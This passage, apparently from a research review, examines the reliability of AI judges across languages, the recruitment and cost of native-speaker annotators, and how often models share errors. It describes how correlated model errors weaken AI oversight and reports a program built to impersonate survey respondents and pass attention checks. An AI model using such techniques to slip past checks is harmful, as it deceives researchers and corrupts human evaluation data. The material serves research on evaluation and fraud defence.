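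A judge that reads a language poorly may miss both strengths and faults, and so give everything a middling score. For example, it might score a good response 5 and a bad one 2 in English, but 4 and 3 in Hindi, while still ranking them correctly. The reward models' scores for different responses were most spread out in English and least spread out in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. This explanation is only a guess, because neither study compares average scores for good and bad responses. If it is right, subtracting a fixed amount from every Hindi score would make the scores of good Hindi responses, which are already too low, even less accurate.

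Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest instead that models give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured how much a response surprised a model by adding up the surprise at each token (a word or piece of a word):

$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, c)$$

Here $t_1, \ldots, t_T$ are the tokens in the response and $c$ is the user's request. The total is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens. Languages with higher totals tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But surprise can't be the whole explanation, because within a single language, three of the four reward models gave lower scores, on average, to more surprising chat responses.

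The earlier finding by Hada and colleagues that GPT-4 gave higher marks than people is compatible with a judge scoring other languages either higher or lower than English. They compared GPT-4's marks with people's, whereas the tests here compare a judge's scores in one language with its own scores in another. Suppose people would give a poor response 2 out of 5 in any language, while the judge gives it 3 in English and 3.5 in Hindi. Both of the judge's scores are too high, but a test without human marks would show only the half-point difference between them. Likewise, a judge that scores Estonian text lower than English text may still score it higher than Estonians would.

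### What three Estonian speakers added

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* describes a test that avoids translation. Six models wrote customer-support dialogues directly in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, using the same mix of industries, customer problems and message counts. GPT-5 mini scored 100 dialogues per model in each language, and the researchers checked whether it ranked the six models in the same order in all three languages.

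The models ranked similarly across the three languages on grammar, readability and fluency. For coherence, the researchers report almost no agreement, with a Kendall's tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. But their published average scores put the models in nearly the same order in all three languages: GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 at the top, Llama 3.3 70B third, Mixtral fourth, and Command R and Llama 3.1 8B at the bottom. Calculating tau from those averages gives about 0.8 or more for every pair of languages, so the reported lack of agreement on coherence looks doubtful.

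The rankings for following instructions did change. The judge, GPT-5 mini, tried to work out from each dialogue which settings the model had received, such as the industry and the customer's problem. It succeeded most often with GPT-4.1 mini's dialogues in Estonian (62%), but its success rate with that model's Finnish dialogues was only 34%. The difference may come from the dialogues rather than the judge, because each model wrote new dialogues in each language and may have followed its instructions better in some languages than in others. Five other judges got nearly the same results on the Finnish dialogues, which also suggests that the dialogues were part of the cause.

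Three native Estonian speakers read 100 of the dialogues and gave the only human scores. They often disagreed, so their scores are a weak standard for the judge, but their comments are useful. They judged that about 84% of the dialogues made sense. The rest included one in which a customer who had bought a bicycle then asked how to pay for it, and another in which a customer wanted to return something that had not arrived. The speakers also objected to an agent who introduced himself as "Harald siin", a word-for-word translation of "Harald here" that Estonians would not normally use.

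Comparing rankings across languages would not have revealed any of this. A model that writes stiff, translated-sounding Estonian may write equally stiff Finnish, and a judge that penalizes neither will look consistent.

### Consistent but wrong

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as judges of responses about images in 25 languages. On the main set of translated pairs, GPT-5 picked the better response 81.7% of the time in English and between 80.6% (Kazakh) and 82.5% in the other languages. Its accuracy barely varied by language, but it was wrong about 19% of the time in all of them. Weaker judges were less consistent across languages. Shown a photo of a dog tied to a bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly rejected an English description that invented an inscription on the bench. In French, it preferred the description with the invented inscription and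 praised the extra detail.

These researchers could measure accuracy because the original English pairs came with a known better response. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) establishes the right verdict without asking anyone to compare responses. Software damages a good answer by cutting off the end, shuffling or repeating sentences, changing numbers, or removing names, so the judge should prefer the original.

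KC tried this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with only ten original answers per language. The judge chose the original 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi and 66% in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the two Swahili answers, the judge gave the same verdict only 48% of the time. The sample is too small for precise comparisons, but a developer could cheaply run a larger version and rule out a judge that fails it.

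Passing such a test would not show that the judge understands local life. Software can shuffle sentences in any language, but it can't insert a cultural error, such as a coffee shop where Bangladeshi readers expect a tea stall, unless someone has specified what those readers expect. The judges tested on *JuICE* missed many errors of this kind. A judge that misses such an error would probably give the same wrong verdict if the story were translated into ten languages.

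### What translation changes

Translation can also make a judge look less consistent than it is. Gureja and colleagues compared versions of their test set translated by Google Translate and by a weaker system. Reward models were 1–3% more accurate on the better translations. When a translation is poor, some of the apparent bias against a language comes from translation errors. Even a good translation can distort the results if it fixes clumsy wording that made the original response worse.

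Native speakers can check whether the better response is still better after translation. For M-RewardBench, they agreed with the original English preference on 84% of a sample in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. After the researchers refined the data, agreement rose to 94%, 95% and 98%. These later figures are not fully independent, because the researchers discussed disagreements with the annotators. Many of the disagreements were about whether a helpful but harmful response should beat a refusal. The researchers also found some cases in which the preference reversed in another language.

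Gureja and colleagues removed prompts about things that exist mainly in English-speaking countries or are hard to translate. This makes the comparison between languages fairer but leaves out many of the questions for which local knowledge matters most. Subject matter seems to affect the results. Zhou, Luo and colleagues had seven judges, including GPT-5.1, choose between right and wrong answers to professionally translated exam questions in 15 languages. The judges did worst in Swahili and Yoruba, and the gap between languages was wider in the humanities and social sciences than in maths and engineering. But the questions were translated from MMLU, so they too included few about life where people speak Swahili or Yoruba.

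For some questions, a judge's verdict should change with the language. A user who asks in Japanese what to bring to dinner at a manager's house probably wants different advice from one who asks in Brazilian Portuguese. If the judge gives a translated response the same high score in both languages, it will pass a consistency test, but one of the users may get bad advice. To find out which verdicts should differ, researchers would have to ask people in Japan and Brazil.

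## Who takes part, and what it costs

Before researchers can ask people in Japan or Brazil, they have to find them, and that can be harder than paying them. Four of the projects described so far went about it in very different ways:

| Project | Who took part | How the researchers found them | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay | £9 an hour |
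| *BLEnD* | 618 people in eight places, 40 in the other eight | Prolific for the 618, direct hiring for the 40 | Above Prolific's own standard |
| SemEval-2026 | At least five people for each of 17 new pairs of language and place | Academics who spoke the language hired them, except for three pairs found through Prolific | Above the local minimum wage |
| Aya | 2,997 registered users, not all of whom contributed | An open website | None |

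### What PRISM's money bought

Human ratings can be cheap when people are easy to reach. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour is about £10.50 each. For 1,500 people that comes to £15,750 before Prolific's fees. The true figure was probably a little lower, because 104 people filled in the survey but never held a conversation. The £15,750 works out at just under £2 for each of the 8,011 conversations, or about 23p per rated response. It leaves out the researchers' time and the custom website, which attackers disrupted twice during the study.

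The participants were less varied than "75 countries" suggests. They were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. All 19 people born in Nigeria and all nine born in India lived somewhere else. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa, so the finding that Mistral 7B ranked higher in Africa is mostly about South Africans. In the Middle East group, 47 of the 50 people were born in Israel. About 65% of all participants described themselves as white, and 59% had a degree. Only 31 participants, or about 2%, were Muslim, compared with roughly a quarter of the world's population.

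Some of this follows from the entry requirements, since participants had to be fluent in English and use a laptop or desktop computer. Singh and colleagues found that 46% of users of Aya's website visited it on phones, so a study that doesn't allow phones may exclude many potential participants.

PRISM was still a big improvement on earlier datasets. In an early Anthropic dataset that Kirk and colleagues use for comparison, 28 people, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback.

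### Where Prolific ran out

Myung and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific for half of the places in *BLEnD*, from 40 people for Indonesia to 119 for the UK. They could not find suitable people on Prolific for the other half, which included South Korea, Algeria and Ethiopia, so they hired five annotators directly for each place. North Korea was the hardest to recruit for. Three of its five annotators had spent less than half their lives there, and all five were over 40.

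Even where Prolific had enough people, many had lived abroad. Three-quarters of the British annotators had spent their whole lives in the UK, but only 1 of the 59 Chinese annotators had always lived in China, and the figures for Iran (4 of 50) and Indonesia (2 of 40) were nearly as low. All of them met the requirement to have spent at least half their lives in the country they represented. Someone who left Tehran at 25 still knows a great deal about growing up there, but may know less about what a school lunch or a phone contract looks like now.

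For the 2026 contest, Ousidhoum and colleagues relied on "language leads", academics who were native speakers of the language and proficient in English. The annotators had to pass a 30-question test. Prolific supplied only the Japanese, French and Australian annotators. A lead can find speakers of Basque or Sri Lankan Tamil whom no website lists, but academics probably tend to know other educated people.

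Aya let anyone join, and participation was very uneven. Asian languages received 58.8% of the contributions and African languages 27.4%, which left under 14% for languages from the rest of the world. Half of the languages in the finished dataset had 15 annotators or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had one each. More than two-thirds of the registered users were aged 18 to 35, and 68% were men. Volunteers were active on an average of five days during the year-long project.

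### What five people can show

Suppose that 63% of the people in a place would name a certain street food. If researchers ask $n$ of them at random, the share who name it will vary from one panel to the next, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is 0.63. That is about 22 percentage points for a panel of five and about 5 for a panel of 100. If three people out of five name the food, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 95%. Noise of this kind helps explain why small groups in PRISM's simulations often picked a model that suited the wider sample badly.

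In *BLEnD*, the top answer got an average of 3.16 votes out of five, which is also 63%. This is weak evidence that most people agree, because the top answer in a small panel tends to look more popular than it is. If a town were split exactly in half between two answers and each person gave one, a panel of five would always give one answer at least three votes. Of the 32 equally likely ways for the panel to vote, 20 give the winner three votes, 10 give it four and two give it all five. The average is 3.44 votes, which is higher than the average in *BLEnD*, although the town has no majority. Real questions have more than two possible answers, and annotators could name up to three, so this doesn't mean that residents were evenly split.

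Small panels are much better at finding common answers than at measuring how common they are. An answer that 63% of people would give has a 99% chance of coming up at least once in a panel of five. An answer that 10% would give has only a 41% chance, and researchers would need to ask 29 people for a 95% chance of hearing it.

Precision also depends on whether the same five people answer every question. On Prolific, Myung and colleagues gave people 30 questions at a time, so different questions had different panels. In Ethiopia, the same five men answered all 500 questions. The two methods are equally precise for any single question, but the Ethiopian method is much less precise for an average over the whole dataset, such as how often residents would agree with an AI judge, because one person's quirks affect every question.

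Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each person gives $m$ answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same person, then $N$ answers are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take a correlation of 0.05, an invented but modest value. If five people answer 500 questions each, their 2,500 answers are worth about 96 independent ones. If each person answers only 30 questions, 2,500 answers are worth about 1,020.

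One Aya volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic without realising that each prompt was supposed to ask for something. The volunteer pasted in part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the response. A mistake like this would hardly matter in a language with 80 volunteers, but it could affect most of the data in a language with three.

### More people from the same pool

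The standard error formula assumes that researchers pick people at random from the whole population, which none of these projects did. If they recruit from a group that differs from the population, a larger sample only describes that group more precisely.

Suppose that 63% of all residents would name the street food, but 80% of young graduates would, and that researchers recruit only young graduates. Their typical error is then

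$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n}}$$

where $p_g$ is the share among graduates (0.80) and $b$ is the gap between graduates and everyone else put together with them (0.17). With five graduates the typical error is about 25 points. With 100 it falls to 17.5, and with 1,000 to 17.0. Almost all of the benefit comes from the first few dozen people, and after that the money would be better spent on finding someone who is not a young graduate.

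*BLEnD*'s records show how lopsided real panels can be. All five annotators for Assam were women, and all five in each of Azerbaijan and West Java were under 30. Four of the five in both Assam and Ethiopia had a master's degree. Among the Chinese annotators on Prolific, more than a third had a master's degree and another 15% had a doctorate. An imbalance of sex or age can easily arise by chance in a panel of five. It may not affect answers to a question about street food, but it could greatly affect answers to one about what a family does at the weekend.

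Researchers can partly correct an unbalanced sample afterwards by giving more weight to underrepresented groups or by leaving out some people from overrepresented ones. Kirk and colleagues rebalanced their British and American samples, which did not quite match recent census figures, but they say this only partly corrected the mismatch. Rebalancing works only if the sample includes some people from the underrepresented group and a record of who they are.

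### Is a country the right unit?

These projects also mostly grouped people by country. But people within a country differ by religion, class, age and dialect, and some of *BLEnD*'s answers show this. Asked which holiday brings the whole family together, Indonesian annotators gave four votes to Eid al-Fitr and three to Christmas. The answers from Northern Nigeria had the same split. An AI judge that learned only the most popular answer would be wrong about millions of Christian families.

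Class is harder to see in the data. When asked what Indonesian families do with a child at the weekend, Indonesian annotators most often answered that they go to the mall. Nearly half of these annotators had a master's degree or a doctorate, and farming families who live far from a mall would probably have answered differently. *PARIKSHA* is a partial exception, because its raters came through a company that focuses on rural and marginalised communities.

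Scores can also vary by language within a country. The 2026 contest has separate question sets for Singapore in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and GPT-4.1's short-answer scores ranged from 85.2% in English to 65.2% in Tamil. In Sri Lankan Tamil it scored 38.6%. The model's command of Tamil can't alone explain the gap between the two Tamil scores, so the place mattered too. But some of the gap could also come from differences between the separately recruited panels of five.

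Larger geographic units are worse proxies for culture. Kirk and colleagues grouped people by world region for some of their analyses, but they warn against treating a region as a culture. They also point out that Australia, Canada and the UK share so much history that they should not count as three independent examples.

Ousidhoum and colleagues accept that anthropologists and sociolinguists use the word "culture" much more broadly than they do in their dataset, but defend national borders as a practical way to collect answers on a large scale. This defence is reasonable because a recruitment website can filter people by country, and a census describes the population that the recruits should resemble. Smaller units quickly become expensive. Dividing each of the contest's 33 pairs into town and countryside and then into three age groups would take 990 people instead of 165, and each group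 of five would still have a standard error of about 22 points.

Dividing a country into regions also does not always reveal much. *BLEnD* treats West Java separately from the rest of Indonesia, and respondents from the two gave some of the most similar answers of any pair in the dataset. Still, the separate panels for West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria show that a region can be a workable unit when there is a reason to single it out.

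The practical defence justifies recruiting by country, but not calling the result "the Indonesian view". An easy improvement is to record each person's region, age and religion with their answers, as PRISM did, so that later researchers can look for differences within the country. Fixed categories for these details can cause problems. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity in their own words, giving 264 different descriptions. GPT-4 Turbo first sorted these into categories, and it labelled someone who had written "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked the labels by hand.

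### Pay, pressure and credit

A fair rate is hard to define across countries. PRISM paid everyone £9 an hour wherever they lived. At the time, British employers had to pay staff aged 23 or over at least £10.42, though the rule generally does not cover self-employed people who do tasks online. In South Africa, £9 would have been several times the minimum wage. The contest's rule of paying above the local minimum avoids underpaying anyone by local standards, but two people can earn very different sums for identical work.

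The terms of the work can matter as much as the pay rate. PRISM's participants received no pay for a stage they did not finish. Myung and colleagues allowed annotators to answer "I don't know" but warned them that overusing it could get their work rejected, which on Prolific normally means no pay. The warning probably discouraged people from skipping questions out of laziness. It also gave annotators who knew nothing about local athletics a reason to guess, and users of the finished dataset can't tell those guesses from informed answers.

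Unpaid work has incentives too. Aya ranked its volunteers on a public leaderboard, where writing a new example earned two points and fully revising an existing one earned three. Halfway through, Singh and colleagues added a quality score based on ratings from other volunteers, along with advice to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Responses then became noticeably longer. The added length may have improved the training data, but it made the responses a poorer guide to how much people would choose to write.

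Volunteering also depends on having spare time, electricity and a safe place to work. Thirty-five people had started on Burmese when civil war stopped the work. The volunteer who led the Armenian work had to leave because of a conflict there, and power cuts ended some meetings early. The organisers tried to send T-shirts as thanks, but they found no carrier for Somalia or Yemen, and sending one to Palestine would have cost $294.

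Myung and colleagues thank 34 annotators by name and mention others who preferred to stay anonymous. PRISM identifies its participants only by code numbers because their conversations cover abortion, religion and intimate relationships. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin" because people give their opinions but have no say in whether a company changes its model and no share in the profits if it does. Many of PRISM's participants still told the researchers that they had enjoyed the task or learned something from it.

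### A budget for ten languages

Suppose a developer wants to check an AI judge in ten languages, with 300 responses in each and three native speakers marking every response. That makes 9,000 human judgments. Every price and time in this budget is invented, and a real project should replace them with its own:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | 9,000 judgments at 6 minutes each, £12 an hour | £10,800 |
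| Training and a qualifying test | 30 people for 2 hours each, £12 an hour | £720 |
| Recruitment fees | 30% of the pay above | £3,456 |
| Language leads | 10 people for 20 hours each, £25 an hour | £5,000 |
| Settling disagreements | 600 responses at 5 minutes each, £25 an hour | £1,250 |
| Dropouts and repeated work | 10% of everything above | £2,123 |
| Total | | £23,349 |

This comes to about £7.80 per response. The budget assumes that the responses and the marking software already exist, that each person marks all 300 responses in their language, and that one response in five causes a disagreement worth settling. It leaves out taxes, translation of the instructions and the developer's own staff.

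The first assumption to test is the marking time. Six minutes might be enough to read a page and score it, but highlighting and explaining each error, as the annotators did for *JuICE*, could easily take 12, which would raise the total to about £38,800.

The AI judge costs very little by comparison. If judging each response takes 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, at £4 and £20 per million tokens, judging all 3,000 responses once would cost £96, or about 3p each. The cost would vary by language because, as Singh and colleagues note, models split text in less widely supported languages into more tokens. Even if the judge cost ten times as much, it would add less than £1,000 to the bill.

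The developer could also spread the same number of judgments over more people. Three people marking 300 responses each produce 900 judgments per language. With the same invented correlation of 0.05, those give about as much information as 56 independent judgments when estimating how often speakers of the language agree with the AI judge. If 30 people per language marked 30 responses each, the 900 judgments would give about as much information as 367 independent ones, more than six times as many. Wages for marking would stay the same, but the developer would have to train 300 people across all languages instead of 30, which would raise the total cost by 40% to £32,615.

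In Spanish or French, this would almost certainly be worth it. In Amharic or Assamese, a developer might have the money for 30 annotators and still struggle to find them. Myung and colleagues could not recruit online for those languages, so they hired five people directly.

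## Whether models and people really make different mistakes

In that invented budget, an AI judge costs about 3p per response, while three native speakers cost nearly £8. The people are worth the extra money only if they catch errors that a second AI judge would miss. Researchers have often measured how much AI models fail on the same items, but rarely whether people fail on different ones. Some people hired as annotators may also be passing on a chatbot's answers.

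### The chance that both evaluators miss an error

Suppose one evaluator misses a share $p$ of errors and another misses a share $q$. If $r$ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same error is

$$pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Every judge tested on *JuICE* missed at least 52% of the errors that people found. Two judges that each miss 52% would together miss 27% if their misses were independent. If the correlation between their misses, $r$, were 0.6, an illustrative value, they would together miss 42%. Out of every 100 errors, the second judge would catch only 10 that the first had missed, instead of 25.

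A more accurate second evaluator also helps, even if it is no more independent. The table shows what both miss when the first misses 52%:

| Correlation of misses | Second evaluator misses 52% | Second evaluator misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 29% |

A fairly accurate evaluator with highly correlated misses (29%) is nearly as useful here as a poor one with independent misses (27%). So native speakers have to be reasonably good at finding errors, and showing that they think differently from models isn't enough.

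Error rates alone only loosely limit how much two evaluators' mistakes overlap. If each evaluator misses 52% of errors, both could miss the same 4% of errors, the same 52%, or anything in between, so researchers have to measure the overlap directly.

### How many errors models share

Models share many errors, at least on English test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although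 the two have no publicly known link.

Random picking is a weak baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong options tempt anyone who half-knows the subject. But that doesn't easily explain why some pairs of models share more wrong answers than others. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more of them. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

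In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. They also showed how it can distort an AI judge's scores. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the smaller Qwen model got 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model got 51%. Among models of similar accuracy, all nine judges tended to give higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled their own.

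The simplest explanation is that a judge can't catch a mistake it would make itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers counted as errors wherever the key was wrong.

These models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of responses in which the better one was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, two judges that each get 8% of pairs wrong would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs at that correlation, compared with 0.6% if their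 errors were independent.

Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. If two judges each get 5% of pairs wrong, independently of each other, and the key is wrong on 3% of pairs, the judges' measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, all of it due to the key. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately adding wrong labels barely raised the correlation among weaker judges. But those judges were wrong about 37% of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference. The same labels would raise the correlation much more among judges that are rarely wrong.

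### Choosing a judge from another company

Developers often choose a judge from a different company than the model it evaluates, but this may do little to prevent shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether claims were true. They took verdicts from the models' written answers and, using simple classifiers called probes, from their internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 within a family of models to 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

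Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore do better to measure the overlap between two particular judges than to rely on the judges having different makers.

Measuring shared errors properly requires items with known answers, but a logical test can reveal some of them without any. The test gives two judges a pair of opposite claims, one at a time, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they have made the same error, because one of the claims must be false. Gorbett and colleagues use the rate of these double contradictions as a minimum for the rate of shared errors. The test misses cases in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. For example, it would not catch judges that accept the claim that jasmine suggests peace in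 Java and reject the claim that it suggests a spirit.

### What a panel of AI judges can fix

A panel can help with problems specific to one judge, such as a bias toward its own writing or an occasional mistake. People often expect more of panels because of the Marquis de Condorcet's 18th-century theorem that if voters are right more often than not and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

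Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct. If the models had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, their majority vote should have been about 94% accurate. It was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8% accurate. On two similar datasets and one of paired responses, the best single model beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

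The survey correction for people who answer many questions also applies to judges that share errors. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and more sophisticated ways of combining their votes barely helped.

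Picking the best judge instead of a panel requires correct answers to test the judges against. Without those answers, a panel at least avoids relying entirely on the worst judge.

Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more varied. These are their results on 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Majority accuracy | Worth in independent judges |
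|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 70.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 88.2% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models, GPT, Claude, Grok and the five small models | 11 | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 |

The mixed panel had the most independent information, but the three strongest judges were more accurate because its weak judges often voted for the wrong response. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best (71.3%). So variety is useful when choosing a panel, but it can't be the only aim.

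Majority voting is a particularly bad way to look for cultural errors. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of independent voters is less accurate than a single voter when each is usually wrong, and the judges tested on *JuICE* missed more than half of the errors that people had found. Three independent judges that each miss 52% of errors would miss 53% by majority vote. If a flag from any of the three counted, they would miss only 14%, but their false alarms would also add up, and someone who knows the place would have to sort them out.

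Nearly all of these measurements are in English. In Amharic, models might share more errors because they learned from the same few texts, or fewer because they guess more often and guess differently. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors, which suggests that models share errors in other languages too, but two judges are too few to be sure.

### Whether people fail on different items

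For comparison, Kohli estimated that human panels, with ten labels drawn per item, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That implies an average error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, well below the models' 0.33 to 0.39. The comparison favors people in two ways. First, the labels were drawn from the pooled answers of a hundred annotators rather than from the same ten people throughout, so the estimate misses habits that a person carries from one item to the next. Second, any disagreement with the human majority counted as an error. If 55 people say "neutral" and 45 say "contradiction", nine models that all say "contradiction" are counted as making nine shared errors, even though they agree with nearly half of the people.

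That second problem makes it hard to tell whether models share mistakes or share a reasonable reading that most annotators happened not to choose. But it doesn't fully explain the overlap between models, because even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

*JuICE* seems to offer a better comparison, because native speakers and AI judges looked for errors in the same text. By a rough estimate from its published figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 46% of the errors that people had found and about 62% of those that people had missed. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that people and models fail on different items. The list of errors leaves out those that everyone missed, which are needed to work out the correlation between human and model mistakes, and a close relative of Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to compile the list.

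Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a rough idea of how many errors are missing from the list. If Gemini's chance of catching an error did not depend on whether people caught it, its recall would be 46% on all errors, including those nobody listed. Its roughly 4,100 catches would then imply about 8,900 errors in total, rather than the 7,470 listed. If people and Gemini tend to miss the same errors, the true total is even higher.

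Researchers could solve this problem by having local writers plant known mistakes in otherwise good stories. Other local readers and an AI judge would look for the mistakes separately, and researchers could then count every planted error that both missed. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, but they would at least allow a direct estimate of $r$ between people and models.

Some evidence in other languages comes from translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared the errors that people and four models marked in translated web text. For most kinds of error, people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. The exceptions were mistranslations, major errors and passages that were not translations, where Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. So human annotators may add more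 to a model's evaluation when errors are subtle than when they are gross. But two rounds of human marking agreed very poorly on which passages had no errors (F1 of 0.18).

The strongest evidence that native speakers catch errors that models miss comes from test questions translated into South Asian languages. For *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), an automated system translated the questions, corrected them and judged the results again. Native speakers then reviewed a random sample of translations that had passed, as well as those that had failed. They rejected 26.9% of the ones that had passed. The most common faults were terms left in the original language, mistranslations, and missing or repeated content. The share of reviewed items they found valid ranged from 46.6% in Tamil to 95.9% in Nepali.

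Many of these faults are fairly obvious, and a better judge might catch them. The random sample was still useful, because reviewing only the failures would have revealed none of them.

People and models may differ partly because they read the instructions differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster. Both kinds made errors on the same items and agreed with each other more than with human labels. Possible causes given in the paper include that the models read the rubric literally, that they tend to avoid giving top marks, and that the human raters followed unwritten conventions. If unwritten conventions are the cause, writing them down might help as much as hiring more people.

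### When the annotator asks a chatbot

All of this assumes that people made the human marks themselves. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested that assumption in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. From keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Those figures are now old, and summarising is an easy task to give a chatbot. A chatbot saves little effort on a pass-or-fail mark, which takes one click, but it is more tempting to use one for explaining each error in a long story, as the *JuICE* annotators had to do.

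Many *CulturalRiddles* writers reported in 2026 that they had brainstormed with AI. This is less serious than pasting in a finished answer, but it still brings a model's associations into material meant to come from people.

Even a minority of annotators who copy a model's verdicts can make an AI judge look much better than it is. If the judge agrees with native speakers on 70% of responses, but a third of the annotators secretly copy their verdicts from the same model, measured agreement rises to 80%. The check would also lose much of its value, because those annotators would miss whatever the judge misses.

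A program can also take the annotator's place altogether. Westwood built one to answer online surveys and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). It kept a consistent identity, remembered its earlier answers and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. The experiment shows that such fraud is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. Languages with few speakers online may be especially exposed, because recruiters who struggle to find annotators in Assamese, for example, have less reason to turn anyone away.

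Researchers have several defences, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- *Asking people not to use AI, and making it inconvenient.* In a follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that about 30% of workers used a language model when nobody mentioned the subject. Asking them not to, together with obstacles such as disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. These measures are cheap and worth using, but they leave a sizeable remainder.
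- *Behavioural signals.* Pasted text and implausibly fast answers can expose a lazy worker. They are much weaker against a purpose-built program. Westwood's took a realistic time to read and typed its answers key by key, with typing errors and corrections.
- *Known annotators.* The 2026 contest mostly found people through academics who spoke the language. This makes it hard for a program to pose as a person, but someone whom the organiser has met can still consult a chatbot at home.
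- *Live or spoken tasks.* An annotator who explains a verdict aloud to another speaker of the language has little chance to look it up, and the listener can also tell whether they really speak the dialect. The reasoning is good, but there seems to be no trial showing how much this improves annotations of AI output.

Live sessions can cover just part of the marking. In the invented budget for ten languages, a language lead could sit in on a tenth of it, or 90 hours, for £2,250. If an annotator's marks look very different when someone is watching, the rest of that person's work is worth rechecking. Being watched may itself change how people mark, so a difference would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove cheating.

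### When a model checks the people

Annotators also make honest mistakes, and some projects now use models to find them. In *Trust but Check*, Belay and colleagues (2026) had a language model review human translations into African languages. Doğruöz and colleagues warn against trusting such reviews too readily, because other research found them unreliable in these languages unless the prompt included worked examples. A model that is weak in Tsonga could replace a good translation with a bad one, and a busy translator might accept the change.

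The risk is smaller if a person makes the final decision. *AmharicStoryQA* (2026), a set of questions about stories in Amharic, used an automatic metric to score the work of its human translators, and the researchers inspected everything that scored below 0.65. Many of the low scores were false alarms, but a few pointed to real translation mistakes, which the researchers corrected. The metric was unreliable but still useful for finding mistakes, since the false alarms only took time to dismiss.

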